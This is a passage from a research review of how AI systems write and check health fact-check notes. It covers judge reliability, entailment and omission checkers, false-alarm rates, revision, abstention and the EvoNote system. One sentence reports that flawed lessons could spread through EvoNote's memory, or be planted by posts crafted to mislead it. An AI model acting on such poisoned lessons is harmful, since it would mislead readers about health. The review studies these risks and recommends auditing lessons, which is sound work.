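| o3 | 95.74% | 94.16% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.64% | 92.90% | 98% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 94.64% | 89.43% | 94% |
| MedGemma-27B | 91.96% | 85.96% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.69% | 80.28% | 89% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.59% | 53.31% | 62% |
| Human contributors | 89.27% | 75.24% | 84% |

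Ministral-8B, the weakest writer, distorted its sources in nearly four in ten notes even when the search had found something relevant. On the other 634 posts, where raters had rejected the human note, o3 and Ministral-8B again scored 98% and 62%, while the human notes fell to 62%.

o3 also reached 98% when it wrote from the volunteers' sources, so better searching doesn't explain its lead over them. But the comparison is unfair to the volunteers. The judge receives only the source passages, which are also what o3 wrote from, whereas a volunteer could draw on the whole page, and anything the volunteer took from elsewhere on it may look like a distortion. The human figure of 84% is therefore probably too low, though it is unclear by how much.

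Three annotators compared human and model notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They preferred o3's notes 87% of the time, GPT-4.1's 77% and MedGemma-27B's 62%. But raters had rejected half of the human notes, and the annotators were judging neutrality and helpfulness as well as accuracy.

Only 5.5% of the rejected human notes passed all three tests, but this is weaker evidence that HealthJudge agrees with the raters than it seems, because HealthJudge was trained on most of those notes. Its data included all 742 Not Helpful notes in the collection, with only 200 held back from training. The benchmark uses 634 of the same 742, so at least 434 of those 634 must have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark's notes as distinct from the training notes, but by their own counts that can be true only of the notes that models wrote.

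### Testing the judge

Three graduate students reviewed 100 of the correctness judge's verdicts, and the majority accepted 99. The students saw each verdict together with the judge's reasoning and decided whether the reasoning justified the verdict. Someone who has just read a fluent explanation of why a note is fine is less likely to notice a flaw that the explanation leaves out. The review therefore shows that the verdicts were defensible, but it does not measure how many distortions the judge missed.

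Testing an automatic judge requires people to label the cases without seeing its answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that decides whether quotations from heart and diabetes guidelines support a model's claims. Two annotators labelled 70 cases blind. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.85, and the judge's agreement with the two annotators individually was 0.86 and 0.81. This is the right kind of test, though the sample was small and both annotators had co-written the paper.

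The wording of the CrowdNotes+ question is also a weakness. A claim that the source doesn't address, such as the one about the sleeping pill in pregnancy, doesn't distort the source, so a judge that applied the question literally would pass it. Although the prompt doesn't require it, GPT-4.1 does flag some of these claims in practice, since missing support was one of the faults that experts found in the 89 human notes it had failed.

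*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a better prompt for checking medical records. It tells the judge to label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed", and to count a plausible claim missing from the reference as not addressed. Certainty is part of the claim, so a claim counts as contradicted if it turns a possibility into a finding or hedges what the reference states outright. Under this rule, changing "no convincing evidence" to "does not cause" would count as contradicted. A judge given only the word "distorts" must decide for itself whether the change matters.

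The result also depends on how much of the source the judge receives. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge could search the guideline sections that the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the missing support was in the source but not in the quotation. A longer extract would show that some health notes judged unsupported are in fact supported, and that others omit a limitation stated in the source.

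GPT-4.1 was also one of the writers, so it graded its own notes. The scores show no obvious favoritism. By this measure, its notes were faithful 98.2% of the time, and notes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were faithful 98.0% of the time. A bigger worry is that GPT-4.1 may miss errors it tends to make itself. If it takes "significant" to mean "large" when it writes a note, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges one. It also judges overlong drafts in full, before the program cuts them.

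Any distortions the judge missed would lower o3's 98%. The judge failed 1.65% of o3's notes that had relevant evidence. Assuming it raised no false alarms, the true figure would be about 97% if it caught half of the distortions and 93% if it caught a quarter. It would have to miss about nine in ten for o3 to do as badly as the human notes. This is reassuring about errors that are visible in the extract, but the calculation can't account for those that only the full page would reveal.

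### What other methods can detect

Researchers have built several other kinds of checker, mostly for medical answers and records rather than fact-check notes. The table shows which of the three errors each kind can detect in principle.

| Method | Unsupported claim | Exaggeration | Misleading framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question about distortion | Sometimes | If the extract contains the limit that the note drops | Rarely |
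| Entailment model | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Statement-by-statement check | Yes | If strength and scope count as part of the statement | No |
| Detector of changed certainty or causality | No | Yes, but only the kind it measures | No |
| Omission test | No | If the missing fact is a qualification | If the missing fact is on its list |

#### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models are usually small and need little compute. *FaithLens* (2025) describes AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million examples from a range of language tasks, and MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic examples and matched GPT-4's performance. It also cites a finding that a small model of this type performs much worse than larger ones on cases that need complex reasoning.

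Medical text is difficult for automatic checkers. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines the votes of three small models trained to copy GPT-4.1's labels on claims from biomedical answers. The combination matched GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims. But its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 95 out of 100 for claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, 53 for supported claims and 41 for contradicted claims, which a fact-checker most needs to catch. The combination is much cheaper than GPT-4.1, at $0.0004 per claim compared with $0.02.

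An entailment model can also rate a claim as supported when the retrieved text merely leaves out the evidence against it. In an example from Ji and colleagues' paper, the claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The model gave a 93% probability that the evidence supported this, because the retrieved text didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness linked to giving such children aspirin. Ji and colleagues therefore added a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects. The graph strongly contradicted the claim, and the combined probability fell to 18%.

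The graph overrides the text only when the two clash sharply. On claims where it changed the verdict, agreement with human reviewers rose from 63.4% to 69.8%. But an incomplete graph can produce false contradictions. This was part of the reason that, with the less complete of the two graphs tested, the share of one model's claims marked as contradicted rose from 14.6% to 27.3%. Checking against a graph also tests whether a claim is accurate, not whether the note is faithful to its source.

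#### Statement-by-statement checks

Checking a note statement by statement is the most direct way to find unsupported claims. The most thorough recent audit of this method is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory and had the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against passages from the guidelines. They ran every question three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

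Masimov and colleagues reviewed by hand all 606 claims the checker flagged, many of which were repeats. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong. The other 87 claims followed another source or a different version of the guideline.

Most of the real errors were small departures from the source. In 42% of them, a number such as a cut-off or a dose had changed. In another 24%, the strength or logic of a recommendation had changed, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". A statement-level check can therefore detect exaggeration if the source gives the strength of the recommendation and the checker compares it with the note.

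The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. Some of this variation may come from the answers, since each run seems to have started from a new answer. To find errors that the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five that were wrong. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

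A checker can fail because it received the wrong passage or because it misread the right one. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) separates these errors because a better search would fix only the first kind.

Several sources can also look like more evidence than they are. For example, a note that links to a paper and its press release cites only one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims give too much credit to repeated evidence from the same trial. With the paper's prompt, the model gives separate scores for how directly a passage supports a claim and how strongly the evidence justifies it. A note checker could do the same.

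#### Detectors of exaggeration

Early detectors of exaggeration scored two texts separately and compared the scores. The task in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* uses a four-level scale of causal strength: no stated relationship, association, conditional cause and direct cause. A note exaggerates if its wording is higher on this scale than its source's, as when "is associated with" becomes "causes".

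*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) extended this to certainty and generality, using about 800 findings from papers, each matched with a news report or tweet. The best models reached F1 scores of 0.58 for causality, 0.56 for certainty and 0.57 for generality. Small models trained for each task beat the general language models of the time.

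The human labels were unreliable, with a kappa of only about 0.2 for agreement between annotators. Wührl and colleagues found that 54% of the reports changed the causal relation, but some of those apparent changes will be noise, because annotators often labelled the same text differently.

Scoring each text separately also hides small changes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the older detectors gave nearly all texts high certainty scores, so a change from "may" to "is" could raise the score only slightly. The paper's judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives both texts at once, without being told which is the original, and decides which one states the main finding with more certainty. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counts as a tie if the two answers contradict each other.

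To test the judge, 129 annotators rated 240 pairs of texts. The judge's rank correlation with their average rating was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, and it beat Wührl and colleagues' classifier by 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25). The annotators disagreed a great deal about these pairs, so the results show that the judge is good at predicting a typical reader's impression, but not that its ratings are correct.

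By this measure, five models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 75% of single-sentence scientific findings that they paraphrased or rewrote as news, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. The figure for news reports written by people was 23.9%, although those writers weren't given the same task. A health note condenses a whole page, so a checker first has to find the source sentence that corresponds to each claim. Belem and colleagues have added such a step but not yet validated it with people. A certainty detector also wouldn't flag a missing "in mice" if the sentence sounded just as confident without it.

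A general judge can look for several kinds of exaggeration at once. The judge used by Zhang and colleagues found 3,145 claims from 14 models that the attached quotations didn't fully support. It classified 87% of them as unsupported additions and 13% as inflated strength, broader scope or an association presented as a cause. Short quotations increase the share of additions, but a checker that looked only for exaggeration would still miss many unsupported claims.

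#### Tests for omission

Selective quotation, which misleads by omission, is the hardest error for a program to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of prompting a language model judge to score accurate notes of medical consultations and copies with one fact removed, added or altered. Counting ties as half, so that guessing would achieve 50%, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

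Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimization within the same format did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues argue that this is because "Is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. Models did better when they listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A version with several steps caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

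Even these methods missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the removed fact again elsewhere. The eight original designs ran without extended reasoning, and a judge from the Gemini family did somewhat better, so current models may do better still.

Applying this to fact-checking isn't simple, because a medical record should contain nearly every important fact from the consultation, while a 280-character note leaves out almost everything in its source. A checker that looked for every fact in the source would flag every note. Instead, the checker needs a short list of facts whose absence would change what readers conclude.

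*OmitEHR* (2026) learns which facts matter from hospital summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It predicted the important sentences in a patient's record better than a prompted model judge did. Health notes have no comparable archive. The closest is the collection of Helpful notes, some of which misreport their sources.

The gap list that Singh and colleagues' system draws up before it searches might be a better starting point. It could also serve as a checklist once the note is written, though nobody seems to have tested this.

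### Why many of the alarms are false

A checker can be right about most notes and still be wrong about many of those it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes distort a source, and that the checker flags 80% of these and 4% of the other 950. It would flag 40 notes correctly and 38 wrongly.

- Distorted notes flagged: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- Sound notes flagged: 950 × 0.04 = 38
- Distorted notes passed: 50 − 40 = 10

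Of the 78 flagged notes, 40 (about half) are distorted. The other 922 notes pass, but 10 of them (about one in 92) are also distorted.

The share of flagged notes that are actually distorted depends heavily on how common distortion is. If 200 of the 1,000 notes were distorted, about 83% of the notes the same checker flagged would be distorted. If only 10 were, the figure would be about 17%. As the writing models improve, a growing share of the flags will be false, even if the checker stays the same.

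The audit of heart guidelines gave results close to this illustration. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, of which Masimov and colleagues estimate that 452 were wrong, and flagged 606, of which 284 were wrong. By that estimate, about 5% of all the claims were wrong, the same rate as in the illustration. The checker caught about 39% of the wrong claims and flagged 2.3% of the correct ones. The estimate of 452 could be anywhere from 95 to 963, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

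The table applies the rates from the medical tests to 1,000 notes, 50 of them faulty. None of these tests used fact-check notes, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Checker | Faulty notes caught | Sound notes flagged | Total flagged | Faulty notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented illustration | 40 | 38 | 78 | 10 |
| Guideline claims | 19 | 22 | 41 | 31 |
| Omissions, in several steps | 12 | 26 | 38 | 38 |
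| Omissions, in one prompt | 18 | 59 | 77 | 32 |

Running several checkers on each note would catch more kinds of error, but the false alarms would add up. Three independent checkers that each wrongly flag 4% of sound notes would together flag about 110 of the 950.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the 606 flagged claims. Keeping only the 383 that it also rejected would have raised the share of real errors from 47% to 61%, but it would have discarded 50 of the 284 real errors.

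The second judge was also useful for claims that the first had passed. The doctor reviewed 100 of these accepted claims. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should start with the notes on which two judges disagree. The order could also depend on severity, so that the reviewer sees a wrong dose before a wrong date. *MedVAL* (2025) has a model grade the risk of errors in a medical text and compares its grades with those of physicians.

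## Revising a draft or withholding it

When a checker flags a note, the operator can correct it or withhold it. A developer would start with good drafting instructions, because they can prevent some of the errors.

### Instructions for the first draft

The most basic instruction is to write only from the supplied passages. *LitSumm*, a system that summarizes research on RNA, tells its model not to use "external sources", because nobody can trace a fact that the model adds from memory, even a correct one. Li and Bakker's prompt also limits the writing model to the evidence it receives, but that evidence is a list of links with short descriptions written by another model. Extracts from the linked pages would be safer, because the descriptions may contain mistakes.

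A program can partly enforce this rule. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, a system released in June 2026 that writes health notes. For each draft, its model has to list the claims, each with the address of a page it has opened, and the program rejects the draft if the list is empty. In a version that read images directly, 36 of 400 runs failed for this reason. But the model fills in the list itself, so it can pair a claim with a page that doesn't support it.

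Claims that there is no evidence for something need their own rule, because a model that searches and finds nothing will often report that nothing exists. *World's First AI Community Note*, a 2025 post by nathanpmyoung, includes the full prompt for an early AI note writer. The prompt forbids mentioning a lack of evidence "unless the source you're going to include says exactly that", because new evidence may have appeared since. It illustrates the general approach with two notes on a rumor that Donald Trump had died. The bad note calls the rumor false, while the good one reports that he was seen golfing on August 29, 2025, and links to the report.

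The aluminum cookware note would pass this test, since its sources contain the words "no convincing evidence". The rule is harder to follow with a new health rumor. No single event can show that a vaccine doesn't cause a disease, so the note writer may have to wait until an agency or a fact-checker addresses the claim. The delay is a drawback, but a handful of searches can't establish that no evidence exists.

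After the model chooses its sources, the same prompt tells it to "literally check the sentences" in its research to see whether they cover the point. A stricter version would make the model copy an exact quotation for every claim before drafting, and a program could then confirm that the words appear on the page. Nobody seems to have tested this on health notes. The check would catch invented support, but not a badly chosen quotation. In Zhang and colleagues' test on medical guidelines, most of the missing support was in the source but not in the quotation, so the quotation should include the sentences around the finding and any limitation stated elsewhere.

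A third instruction would require the draft to carry over the population, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* includes a study's design, population and date among the things that determine whether a source is adequate. For the invented sleeping-pill study, the model would first record "people followed for a year", "2 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000" and "observational, low certainty". It could then write:

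In one study, 2 in 1,000 people who used the pill developed a heart rhythm disorder within a year, compared with 1 in 1,000 who didn't use it. The study can't show that the pill caused the disorder.

That takes about 160 characters, so these details fit within the limit. Asking for specific details is probably also safer than a general request for accuracy, which made some models exaggerate more. EvoNote comes closest to testing such a rule, because it reuses reminders about denominators, causation and uncertainty from earlier posts.

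### Checking and rewriting each statement

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of automatic correction in medicine. A model writes an answer from medical guidelines and splits it into single facts, typically seven. For each fact, the program retrieves seven new passages, and the model labels the fact true or false. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times, then puts the corrected facts back into the answer.

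Medical reviewers assessed the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four sets of questions.

| Questions | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a cancer clinic | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

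The first row probably overstates the system's performance, because the researchers tuned their prompts on those questions. On the other three sets, the system missed about half of the false facts. The abstract's figure of up to 80% is for hallucinations only and comes from MedGemma-27B on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught 50% of hallucinations on those questions and between 0% and 38% on the other sets. Only about 1% or 2% of GPT-4o's facts were hallucinations, so its detection rates are based on very few cases.

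A false alarm can do more damage in a system that rewrites flagged facts than in one that only flags them, because the model may replace a correct fact with a false one. In the clinic cases, GPT-4o's rewrites made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false. On the tuning questions, MedGemma-27B's rewrites made 44% false. Overall, the process still improved more answers than it harmed.

Splitting answers into facts is less clearly worth the extra work with a strong model. Vladika and colleagues compared their method with self-refine, in which a model criticizes its whole answer and revises it. On a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, self-refine helped GPT-4o more (2.9 points against 1.1), while checking each fact helped the small Llama 3.2 3B more (4.4 points against 0.8). For three recent Gemini models, the difference was not significant. The benchmark rewards answers that cover the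 guidelines' recommendations, so these results don't show which method makes a short note more faithful.

Checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. That would matter less for a note, which contains only a few statements.

The prompt should explicitly tell the model to look for errors. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a combination of Gemini and GPT models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline document when told to act as auditors. When asked to write an update, models copied existing errors, including an invalid trial number from a published paper.

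Deleting an unsupported statement is often better than rewriting it, because deletion saves space and can't introduce a new claim. But it can remove a necessary qualification, so the program should recheck the whole note.

Shortening a note carries the same risk. When an EvoNote draft is too long, the program has the model shorten it, up to five times. Under the prompt, the model must not change the meaning "unless needed for brevity", an exception that could let it cut "in mice" or "may". The model gets the draft and its list of claims and links, but not the linked pages. The check against the sources should therefore come last, on the exact text the program will submit.

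### Withholding the note

If a statement still fails after revision and the note needs it, the program should publish nothing. A system can also abstain before drafting, as Li and Bakker's does. GPT-5-mini reads the post and the research and chooses one of three answers: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence. Under its prompt, the model should write a note only when the evidence "clearly shows" that the main claims are false or misleading, and decline when unsure.

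These decisions removed 29.0% of posts as unlikely to seem misleading and 6.9% for insufficient evidence. The final checks cover links, length and opinionated wording, but not whether the note is faithful to its source. The early bot described by nathanpmyoung did check this, by downloading the linked page and having Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the text supported the note.

That bot's prompt also separates a correction "with trustworthy citation" from one without. The distinction is useful for health notes because a model may correctly identify a post as wrong from its training and still have no source that shows it.

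Abstention has a cost, and Li and Bakker measured part of it by looking at what happened to the posts their system had skipped.

| Reason for skipping | Later got a human note | Later got a Helpful human note |
|---|---|---|
| No note needed | 38.55% | 7.76% |
| Not enough evidence | 45.09% | 12.22% |

Of every 1,000 posts the system considered, it skipped about 31 on which a volunteer later wrote a Helpful note. Some of these were probably missed opportunities. The share was higher for posts with "not enough evidence", which suggests that volunteers sometimes found sources the system couldn't. But Helpful status doesn't prove that a note was accurate, and the system might not have written an equally good one.

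How cautious a system should be depends on how much harm a bad note does. Let *p* be the probability that a note is sound, *B* the benefit of a sound note and *H* the harm of a misleading one. Publishing is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a misleading note does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the system should publish a note only when the probability that it is sound exceeds 80%. The threshold should be much higher when the possible error is a wrong dose than when it is a wrong date. This probability is hard to estimate because models tend to be overconfident.

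### How EvoNote works

EvoNote combines several of these remedies and adds a memory of earlier posts. It runs on MedGemma-27B and works from text, so other models first describe any images or video.

1. Claim analysis. The model identifies the main claims and the questions that would settle them. It also receives up to four stored lessons whose descriptions share the most words with its summary of the post.
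2. Search. The model chooses one action at a time, either running a web search or opening a page. It can make up to 5 searches and 12 page visits, within a total of 15 steps.
3. Write or abstain. After at least one search and one visit, the model may also write the note or give up for lack of evidence.
4. Judgment. A model judge reviews the whole process and rates it unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent. An excellent note explains the issue in plain language, shows why it matters, suggests a safe next step where relevant and acknowledges uncertainty.
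5. Storing lessons. The model turns the judge's comments into short rules, each with the type of post it applies to, the action to take and the stage at which to take it. For example, a post with a striking statistic might call for checking the original source and the denominator.

The judge's comments affect only later posts. The system doesn't revise the note that prompted them, although this would be easy to add.

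The test set contained 1,200 health posts, each with a human note. EvoNote took just under two minutes per post, and its notes beat the human ones 89.6% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. It seems to have withheld a note rarely, if ever, since it produced one of acceptable length for all 400 image posts. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether EvoNote withholds notes when it should.

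EvoNote's 89.6% win rate includes many wins over poor human notes. Raters on X had rejected half of the human notes, and only 460 of the 1,200 passed the automatic CrowdNotes+ tests for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. A note that passed these tests beat one that failed. If both passed or both failed, GPT-4.1 compared them by the same four qualities that EvoNote's own judge rewards, without seeing the sources. EvoNote won 74.1% of the comparisons with the 460 human notes that passed, which implies that it won about 99% of the others. The 74.1% is a better estimate of how it compares with a competent volunteer.

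Human annotators also preferred EvoNote's notes. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, a majority of three annotators chose EvoNote's note 95 times. But they too compared the notes on those four qualities and did not check them against their sources.

### How often EvoNote misreported its sources

Averaged over text, image and video posts, 97.0% of EvoNote's notes had relevant evidence and 88.8% also passed the correctness test. The share of notes with relevant evidence that failed it is:

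1 − 88.8 / 97.0 = 8.4%

Of the 1,164 notes that had relevant evidence, 98 still misreported it, according to the model judge. The table shows the same calculation for versions of EvoNote with parts removed and for CrowdNotes+ running on the same model.

| Writer | Preferred to human note | Passed all tests | Misreported relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoNote | 89.6% | 81.2% | 8.4% |
| Lessons fixed before the test | 84.8% | 73.2% | 13.6% |
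| No lessons | 84.3% | 71.8% | 16.0% |
| No lessons or claim analysis | 79.4% | 67.0% | 19.1% |
| CrowdNotes+ | 69.2% | 64.9% | 12.4% |
| Human contributors | – | 38.3% | 27.4% |

The lessons cut the rate of misreporting from 16.0% to 8.4%, while the preference rate rose by only about five points. This is the best evidence so far that better instructions can make health notes more faithful. But it comes from a single run of each version and doesn't separate the effect of lessons about uncertainty or causation from that of the other lessons.

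Without its lessons, EvoNote misreported its evidence more often than CrowdNotes+ did, but its notes were preferred to the human notes far more often. A developer who looked only at preference rates would have chosen the less faithful system. EvoNote's extra searching may have contributed to the errors, since models make more mistakes when they have more material to combine.

### When a stored lesson is wrong

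A bad lesson can affect many notes. Suppose EvoNote writes that myocarditis is more common after infection than after vaccination, and its judge scores the note highly for putting the risk in context. The system might then store a rule that any note on a post mentioning a vaccine side effect should say that infection carries a greater risk. That rule would produce a misleading note whenever the post was about myocarditis in young men.

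This example is invented, but the design would allow it. The system adds lessons after each post and never removes any. By the end of the test, it had 4,277 lessons for searching and writing. It also learns from its own judge's assessments of its work, so a mistake that the judge shares with the writer can become a lesson. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that flawed lessons could spread and that someone could plant them by posting claims designed to mislead the system. They recommend auditing lessons, revising them and deleting old ones.

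Lessons that are sound individually can also crowd out important information. For example, a note that ends with "talk to your doctor" has less room to explain that a study was small. Of the lessons about writing, 30.9% recommend adding a safe next step, 24.6% a practical implication and 22.8% background or wider context. Only 11.3% are mainly about uncertainty or the limits of the evidence.

A developer could test each new lesson on a fixed set of old posts before storing it, and reject the lesson if it made more notes fail the correctness test. The test posts would have to include cases where the usual advice is wrong, such as the one about young men.

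### Do caveats make a correction less convincing?

A developer might hesitate to require caveats if they weakened the correction. The evidence is limited but fairly encouraging. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 adults in China a false claim that pregnant women shouldn't have the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The correction was either one-sided, giving only the evidence for safety, or two-sided, acknowledging common worries before rebutting them.

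Participants then rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine, from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right). The average rating was 5.65 after the two-sided correction and 5.34 after the one-sided correction, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the label attributed the correction to an AI chatbot, the averages were 5.56 and 5.09. The benefit of the two-sided correction did not differ significantly between the chatbot, the health authority and the unnamed source.

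However, the two-sided message raised a worry and then dismissed it, whereas a caveat such as "the study can't show cause" still holds at the end of the note. Persuasion researchers distinguish messages that rebut opposing arguments from those that only acknowledge them, and some early work suggested that raising such arguments could create doubt. Xu and colleagues tested only the rebutting kind. They also had no group that read the false claim without a correction, so the experiment can't show how much either version changed people's minds.

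Other experiments they describe had mixed results. In one, two-sided corrections worked especially well on people who strongly believed the misinformation. Studies of e-cigarettes and the HPV vaccine suggest that the effect depends on people's experience, their interest in the topic and the format of the message.

This supports conceding in a note the part of a post that is right, for example that mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis. It doesn't show whether a caveat about weak evidence makes a note less persuasive. If the caveat changes what the finding means, the note needs it either way, because leaving it out would misreport the source.

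### One note, revised

A post in Fu and colleagues' test set showed a headline about a "143,233% surge" in fatal cancers among vaccinated Americans, supposedly from official CDC data. EvoNote's note cited one page, Science Feedback's *Incorrect claim that COVID-19 vaccines caused a 143,233% surge in cancer*. The table compares the note's four main statements with that page.

| Statement in the note | What the page contains | Revision |
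|---|---|---|
| The claimed surge is false | The calculation is wrong and can't show that vaccines cause cancer | Explain why |
| The figure originated with the website The Exposé | It "most likely" came from an article there on 8 December 2023 | Delete |
| Fact-checkers have debunked it | The page is a single fact-check | Delete |
| The CDC has not reported such a surge | The figure isn't from a CDC report | Use the page's narrower claim |

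The hedge in the second row matters because the December article can't have been the figure's first appearance, although the page goes on to state flatly that The Exposé calculated it. Dapcevich (2023), in *CDC Did NOT Confirm 143,233% Increase in 'Turbo-Cancers' Due to 'mRNA Jabs'*, had already checked the same number that September. The Exposé may have published it earlier, but the note doesn't need to settle whether it did.

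The note's biggest omission is what the number measures. The number compares how often people reported cancer after COVID-19 vaccines and after flu vaccines in VAERS, a US government database of health problems that follow vaccination. Anyone can file a report, whatever caused the problem. Health workers must report all serious problems after a COVID-19 vaccine but only certain ones after a flu vaccine, so a higher count for COVID-19 vaccines is expected. EvoNote's judge flagged that the note didn't explain the limits of VAERS. The system stored a lesson about this but didn't revise the note.

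The figure also contains an arithmetic error. Science Feedback corrects the ratio between the two reporting rates from 1,433 to 143, but it uses rounded rates. The underlying counts are 2,579 reports for 606 million COVID-19 doses and 64 reports for 1.72 billion flu doses, which give a ratio of about 114. A note that repeated "143 times" would be faithful but not quite accurate, so the revision leaves the ratio out:

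This figure comes from comparing cancer reports after COVID-19 and flu vaccines in a US government database, not from a CDC report. The database accepts reports whatever the cause, and reporting rules are stricter for COVID-19 vaccines. Reports alone can't show that a vaccine caused cancer.

That is 272 characters, with room for the link. The note claims only that these reports can't show that the vaccines cause cancer, not that the vaccines don't cause it. The rule about lack of evidence would allow the stronger wording, because a CDC spokesperson told Dapcevich that there was "no evidence to date" of such an effect. But adding that statement and its date would take about 75 characters, and the part about reporting rules would have to be cut. That part answers the post's argument directly, so it is probably the better use of the space, though a reader who only wants to know whether the vaccines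 are safe might prefer the CDC's statement.

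## Review by human raters and correction after publication

Volunteer raters can still stop a note when the writer and its filters have missed an error. They stop some notes that misreport a source, but they approve many others that do the same.

### Helpful notes that misreport a source

Wu and colleagues ran their automatic checks on 634 human-written health notes that raters had found Helpful. For 68 of them, the judge found no relevant source passage. Another 89 (14%) had relevant evidence but misreported it. In total, about a quarter of the notes failed one of these two checks.

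Two experts read the 89 notes and agreed on three recurring causes:

- The cited source didn't back up the claim.
- The note distorted facts from the source or presented them selectively.
- The note drew a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed.

The figure of 89 is only approximate, because the model judge worked from short extracts and could err in either direction.

Wu and colleagues conclude that raters reward "stylistic fluency over factual rigor". That may be right, but they didn't test whether raters prefer a fluent note to a clumsy one with the same content. A simpler explanation may be that raters don't always open the cited links. One note cited an irrelevant American Heart Association page to rebut a false vaccine claim, but a rater who already knew the claim was absurd had little reason to open a link to the Association's own newsroom.

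Raters' verdicts do contain some information about faithfulness. Among the notes that raters found Not Helpful, 27.1% misreported relevant evidence, nearly twice the share among Helpful notes. Wu and colleagues' full collection had 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful notes, so a rough estimate of how many errors get through is:

- Misreported evidence, found Helpful: 2,971 × 14.0% ≈ 417
- Misreported evidence, found Not Helpful: 742 × 27.1% ≈ 201
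- Faithful, found Helpful: 2,971 × 75.2% ≈ 2,235
- Faithful, found Not Helpful: 742 × 44.3% ≈ 329

By this estimate, raters approved 67% of the notes that misreported relevant evidence and 87% of the faithful ones. The estimate assumes that the judge was right and that the tested notes were typical of the collection. It also leaves out the majority of notes, which never get a verdict. Even so, rater review is a weak filter if raters approve two-thirds of the misreported notes they rule on.

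### Why another study found 97% of notes accurate

In 2024, John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues published a much more favorable assessment in the medical journal *JAMA*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* summarizes the results. The team randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of them accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate.

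The reviewers also graded the sources that the notes cited. They found that 49% of notes cited high-credibility sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 44% cited moderate-credibility sources, such as news stories and fact-checking sites. The other 7% cited weaker sources, such as blogs and tabloids. Before settling their disagreements, the reviewers agreed on accuracy for 96% of notes and on source credibility for 87%.

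Ayers and colleagues assessed whether notes were accurate and their sources credible, while Wu and colleagues tested whether notes were faithful to their sources, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A true note that misreports the peer-reviewed paper it cites could get top marks in the first study and fail in the second.

If both sets of results applied to the same 100 notes, about 14 would misreport relevant evidence, but at most three would be less than fully accurate. At least 11 would therefore be accurate notes that misreport their source. The real overlap is unknown because the studies covered different notes and only one was limited to vaccines.

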